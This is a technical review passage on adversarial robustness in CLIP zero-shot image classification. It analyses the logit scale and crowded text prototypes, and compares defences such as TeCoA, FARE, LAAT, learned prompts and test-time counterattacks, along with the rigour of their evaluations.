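The scale is learned, starting at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07). Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the trained model's logit as 100 times the cosine, so the scale apparently rose to the cap. Ranjan and colleagues had seen a similar incentive to increase a learned scale in face verification.

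At s = 100, small differences in cosine produce large differences in probability. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.28, 0.23 and 0.18 with the prototypes for dog, cat and aeroplane. With only these three classes, the probability of dog is 0.99, whereas at s = 1 it would be 0.35.

### Crowded text prototypes

CLIP's class prototypes are text embeddings, and nothing in its training spreads the classes of a particular dataset evenly over the sphere. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, found that the average cosine between the text prototypes of CIFAR-100's classes was between 0.70 and 0.78 for five CLIP text encoders, compared with −0.01 for evenly spaced prototypes. Random sentences from Wikipedia also had high cosines with one another, so the wording of the class sentences is not the cause.

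Li and colleagues argue that crowded prototypes lie closer to the decision boundaries and leave more room for adversarial examples. This is true of a feature vector that sits exactly on its prototype. But a softmax ignores much of the crowding. Let w̄ be the average of the prototypes and write ŵ_k = w̄ + v_k. Then

s u·ŵ_k = s u·w̄ + s u·v_k

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels. Subtracting w̄ from every prototype would remove most of the crowding without changing any label, probability or PGD step.

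Crowding does reduce the logit differences. If the average cosine between 100 prototypes is 0.76, the vectors v_k have a typical length of 0.49, compared with 1 for evenly spaced prototypes. This has roughly the same effect as halving the scale, and a scale of 100 more than compensates for it.

The position of the image vector matters more than the crowding of the prototypes. In the example above, the cosine with the dog class exceeds the cosine with the cat class by 0.05. If the two prototypes have a cosine of 0.76, they are 0.69 apart, so u is 0.05/0.69 ≈ 0.07 from the boundary, and an attacker needs to turn u by only about 4°. *TIMA* (2024) tracks the same difference in cosine with the sign reversed, as the cosine with the most confusing class minus the cosine with the correct one, which is the C&W loss applied to cosines.

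### Accuracy under small perturbations

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested CLIP on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, including CIFAR-10, car models, flowers and satellite photographs. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with the first two attacks in AutoAttack (APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR), running each attack for 100 steps. They used only APGD-CE on the one two-class dataset, because DLR is undefined for two classes. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are vision transformers, and ViT-L/14 is the larger.

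| Image encoder | Test data | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 other datasets | 64.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 74.9% | not given | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 13 other datasets | 73.1% | not given | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A limit of 1/255 lets the attacker change each colour value in an ordinary digital image by only one level out of 256, yet such changes made CLIP wrong almost every time. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) later reported similar results. Attacks reduced accuracy from 85.09% to 0.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.16% to 0.21% on CIFAR-100.

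Unit-norm prototypes therefore gave CLIP no useful protection. A controlled comparison would need a second model with a standard softmax, trained on the same 400 million pairs, but even without one, the benefit of normalisation in the ViT-B/32 model can't exceed the 0.3% average accuracy that remained at 1/255. Crowding is a weak explanation for the failure, because classifiers with evenly spaced prototypes also lost nearly all their accuracy when trained only on clean images. The large scale can't have hidden much robustness either, since the attacks succeeded.

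### Fine-tuning the image encoder with text prototypes

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first of the main repairs, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). TeCoA continues training the image encoder on adversarial images from ImageNet, with cross-entropy on the cosines between each image and the class texts. The text encoder stays fixed. TeCoA is thus adversarial training with a normalised softmax, like hypersphere embedding but with frozen prototypes and no margin. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), Mao and colleagues designed it this way because ordinary adversarial training breaks the match between images and texts that zero-shot classification relies on.

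Mao and colleagues report an average robustness gain of more than 31 points over CLIP on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues note that the original tests used the weaker, untargeted form of the DLR attack. When they retested the published ViT-B/32 model with the targeted form at ε = 1/255, its accuracy was 35.8% on ImageNet and averaged 38.2% on the 13 other datasets. The improvement is therefore real, but at 4/255 these figures dropped to 3.4% and 9.8%.

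Part of that weakness came from the training settings. The original model was trained for ten epochs on ImageNet with two-step PGD. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs with ten-step PGD at the same ε, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3% on clean images and from 35.8% to 53.2% under attack at ε = 1/255. Average accuracy under attack barely changed on the other datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the revised settings in its TeCoA comparisons.

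### Fine-tuning without text

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with TeCoA's loss. It uses only the ImageNet prototypes, so training can distort the features that separate other classes. And it depends only on cosines, so the length of each image vector can drift freely. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels and no texts. If z₀(x) is the original encoder's vector for the clean image, FARE trains a new encoder z to minimise

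L = max_{‖δ‖∞≤ε} ‖z(x + δ) − z₀(x)‖²

The attack pushes the image vector as far as it can from its original position, and training pulls it back. Like the MMC loss, the squared distance penalises changes in both length and angle. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine with any text changes by at most 2‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖/‖z₀(x)‖. Keeping the image vectors in place therefore protects zero-shot classification for every possible class name.

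The table compares the two methods on ViT-L/14 under the same two AutoAttack components. In each cell, the first number is for ImageNet and the second is the average over the other 13 datasets.

| Method | Training ε | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 74.9% / 73.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% / 60.0% | 62.3% / 43.6% | 37.3% / 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% / 67.0% | 46.1% / 43.1% | 16.6% / 20.5% |
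| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% / 54.2% | 60.6% / 42.3% | 44.3% / 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% / 61.1% | 52.4% / 45.9% | 33.3% / 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is clean accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet, which is about seven points higher. On Stanford Cars, training at 4/255 reduced clean accuracy from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA but only to 63.8% with FARE. The two methods are much closer in robustness on these datasets, though TeCoA is clearly better against the larger attack when both are trained at 2/255. TeCoA also does better on ImageNet, as expected, since it trains with ImageNet's labels.

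Schlarmann and colleagues then measured how far the image vectors had moved, using an attack that maximises the squared distance from the original clean vector. At ε = 4/255, the average squared distance was 904 for the undefended encoder, 335 for TeCoA and 82 for FARE, with both defences trained at 4/255. TeCoA's average was already 293 on clean images. These distances include changes in length, which don't affect zero-shot labels, so they don't translate directly into accuracy. They are consistent with TeCoA losing more clean accuracy on other datasets.

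The length of the image vector can matter in systems that use the image encoder for something other than cosine similarity. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, scored an average of 76.2 on four tasks with the original CLIP encoder, 55.2 with TeCoA and 65.0 with FARE (both trained at 4/255). Schlarmann and colleagues attribute such losses partly to changes in vector length. But LLaVA takes its input from an earlier layer of the encoder, not the final vector, so general distortion of the features may be the bigger cause.

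Later methods combine the two approaches. PMG-AFT adds a term to the adversarial classification loss that keeps predictions close to those of the original CLIP. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, models trained on a small version of ImageNet at ε = 1/255 had the following CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.64% | 33.67% |
| PMG-AFT | 70.68% | 40.71% |
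| FARE | 74.46% | 19.65% |

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) continues in this direction. It limits how far each image's features may drift, and sets that limit based on how the original text encoder responds near the image.

The most impressive results come from using adversarial examples during pre-training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) introduces ΔCLIP, which was trained on adversarial images from a large and varied dataset. Its clean accuracy matches or exceeds that of ordinary CLIP models. Under Schlarmann and colleagues' evaluation protocol, its robust accuracy on Stanford Cars was about 75 points higher than that of FARE trained at 4/255, or almost seven times as high. Although ΔCLIP and FARE differ in training data and computation as well as in method, the result suggests that much of the clean accuracy lost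 in fine-tuning comes from adapting briefly to one dataset and could be avoided.

### Spreading the text prototypes

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the crowding directly. Their method, LAAT, first rotates the prototypes so that their centre lies at the pole of the sphere. It then multiplies every prototype's angle from the pole by the same factor, chosen so that the furthest prototype reaches 90°, and rotates them all back. Similar classes remain neighbours. For CIFAR-100 and the ViT-B/16 text encoder, this reduced the average cosine between prototypes from 0.76 to 0.20. They then trained an image network adversarially against the new prototypes.

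The table shows how accuracy changed with each added part of the method. The test used a small convolutional network and CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the test classes don't appear in training. Each task had five classes, so guessing would score 20%. The attack was 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise cosine with original prototype | 41.91% | 27.91% |
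| Same, with spread prototypes | 46.98% | 32.71% |
| Softmax on cosines, with spread prototypes | 54.02% | 37.69% |
| Same, plus a term keeping clean and attacked features similar | 55.60% | 40.12% |

The first two rows show that spacing matters when the loss pulls each feature vector towards its own prototype. With crowded prototypes, that loss draws all the classes into the same small region. A softmax on cosines doesn't require features to lie close to their prototypes, because its loss depends only on how far the correct class's cosine exceeds the others. When Li and colleagues switched to it, the average cosine between features and their correct prototypes fell from 0.455 to 0.205, yet accuracy rose. The table has no row for a softmax with the original prototypes, so it doesn't show how much spreading the prototypes helps with the type of loss that TeCoA uses.

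Li and colleagues suggest that crowding may explain why TeCoA failed against large perturbations. Their ViT-B/32, trained with LAAT on ImageNet, kept 41.12% accuracy on STL-10, a dataset of ten object classes, under PGD at ε = 8/255. TeCoA trained at the same ε kept 1.46%, but the two methods also used different training recipes. Schlarmann and colleagues later got 44.3% on ImageNet at 4/255 from TeCoA with ordinary text prototypes, so crowding doesn't prevent adversarial training from working at that perturbation size.

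LAAT also provides a test of the scale. The table gives results for the complete method on CIFAR-FS.

| Scale s | 33 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.37% | 51.43% | 58.80% | 56.07% | 55.60% |
| PGD-20 | 32.51% | 35.23% | 37.52% | 40.17% | 40.12% |

As s falls from 33 to 5, clean and PGD accuracy both rise, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Below s = 5, clean accuracy falls while PGD accuracy rises by another 2.6 points. If the attack used each model's own scale, this rise could be due to PGD's known weakness at small scales. AutoAttack reduced the s = 1 model's accuracy to 36.45%, which is 3.7 points below its PGD result, a difference larger than the apparent gain. Li and colleagues gave no AutoAttack results for the other scales and tested their ImageNet models only with PGD.

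### Learned prompts

Another defence needs less computation because it leaves both encoders unchanged and learns the text prompt instead. It replaces some words of the class sentence with trainable vectors and trains them on adversarial images, often with only 16 labelled images per class. This moves the prototypes ŵ_k of the normalised softmax. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, 2024) reports that a single learned word raised clean accuracy by an average of 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points at ε = 4/255, compared with hand-written prompts.

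Moving the prototypes can't slow how fast the image vector u turns as pixels change, because ∂u/∂x depends only on the image encoder. If an attacker can turn u almost anywhere, no arrangement of prototypes will help much. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) supports this with a test on a ViT-B/16 image encoder, where learned text prompts alone reached an average robust accuracy of 3.86%. The paper concludes that text prompts do poorly when the image encoder is less robust, and recommends learning prompts for both encoders. A visual prompt is a set of learned values fed into the image encoder, so it can change ∂u/∂x even though the encoder's weights stay fixed.

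Researchers have tested these methods to different standards:

- *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces FAP, which learns prompts for both encoders, and attacks it with APGD-CE and APGD-DLR at ε = 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.
- *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) runs all four AutoAttack components. Its method beat FAP on 10 of 11 datasets, by 3.29 points on average.
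- *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses APGD-CE and APGD-DLR on two datasets, and reports 68.93% accuracy on photographs of pet breeds at ε = 4/255.
- *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), which trains "decoy" prompts alongside the real ones, uses 100-step PGD at ε = 1/255 and 4/255.

The 68.93% score is surprisingly high for a model trained with two-step PGD at only 1/255. TeCoA trained at 4/255 scored 55.2% on the same dataset, although it was not trained on labelled pet photographs. Running Square Attack as well would help rule out gradient masking.

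Defining the classes with text makes the text a second possible target for attack. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, point out that small changes to a text can shift its CLIP vector considerably, and fine-tune the text encoder to resist them. This vulnerability matters wherever an attacker can edit the text, but in ordinary zero-shot classification the defender writes the class names and can compute the prototypes in advance.

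### Correcting the image at test time

Several recent defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and try to undo the perturbation at test time. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, add random noise to the image and use the resulting vector to search for a path from the adversarial position back towards a clean one. They report an average gain of 9.77 points in robust accuracy over earlier methods on 16 datasets. *Diversifying Counterattacks* instead adds its own perturbation to the incoming image. With this defence, CLIP had 81.99% clean accuracy and 47.78% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, well above the fine-tuned models in the same comparison.

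Such figures are hard to trust without an adaptive attack, because a small correction may be enough to undo an attack designed for plain CLIP. Using AutoAttack doesn't solve this if it runs on the undefended model. *ATAC* (2025) used an extended version of AutoAttack at ε = 1/255 and 4/255, and reports accuracy comparable to or above the clean baseline. A defended model's true robust accuracy can't exceed its own clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Results this close to the clean level suggest that the attack didn't account for the correction.

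*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) proposes a defence that counterattacks using several altered copies of the image. Besides standard AutoAttack, it uses a more suitable test, a version of PGD that creates these copies and applies the counterattack at every step, so the attacker optimises against the complete system.
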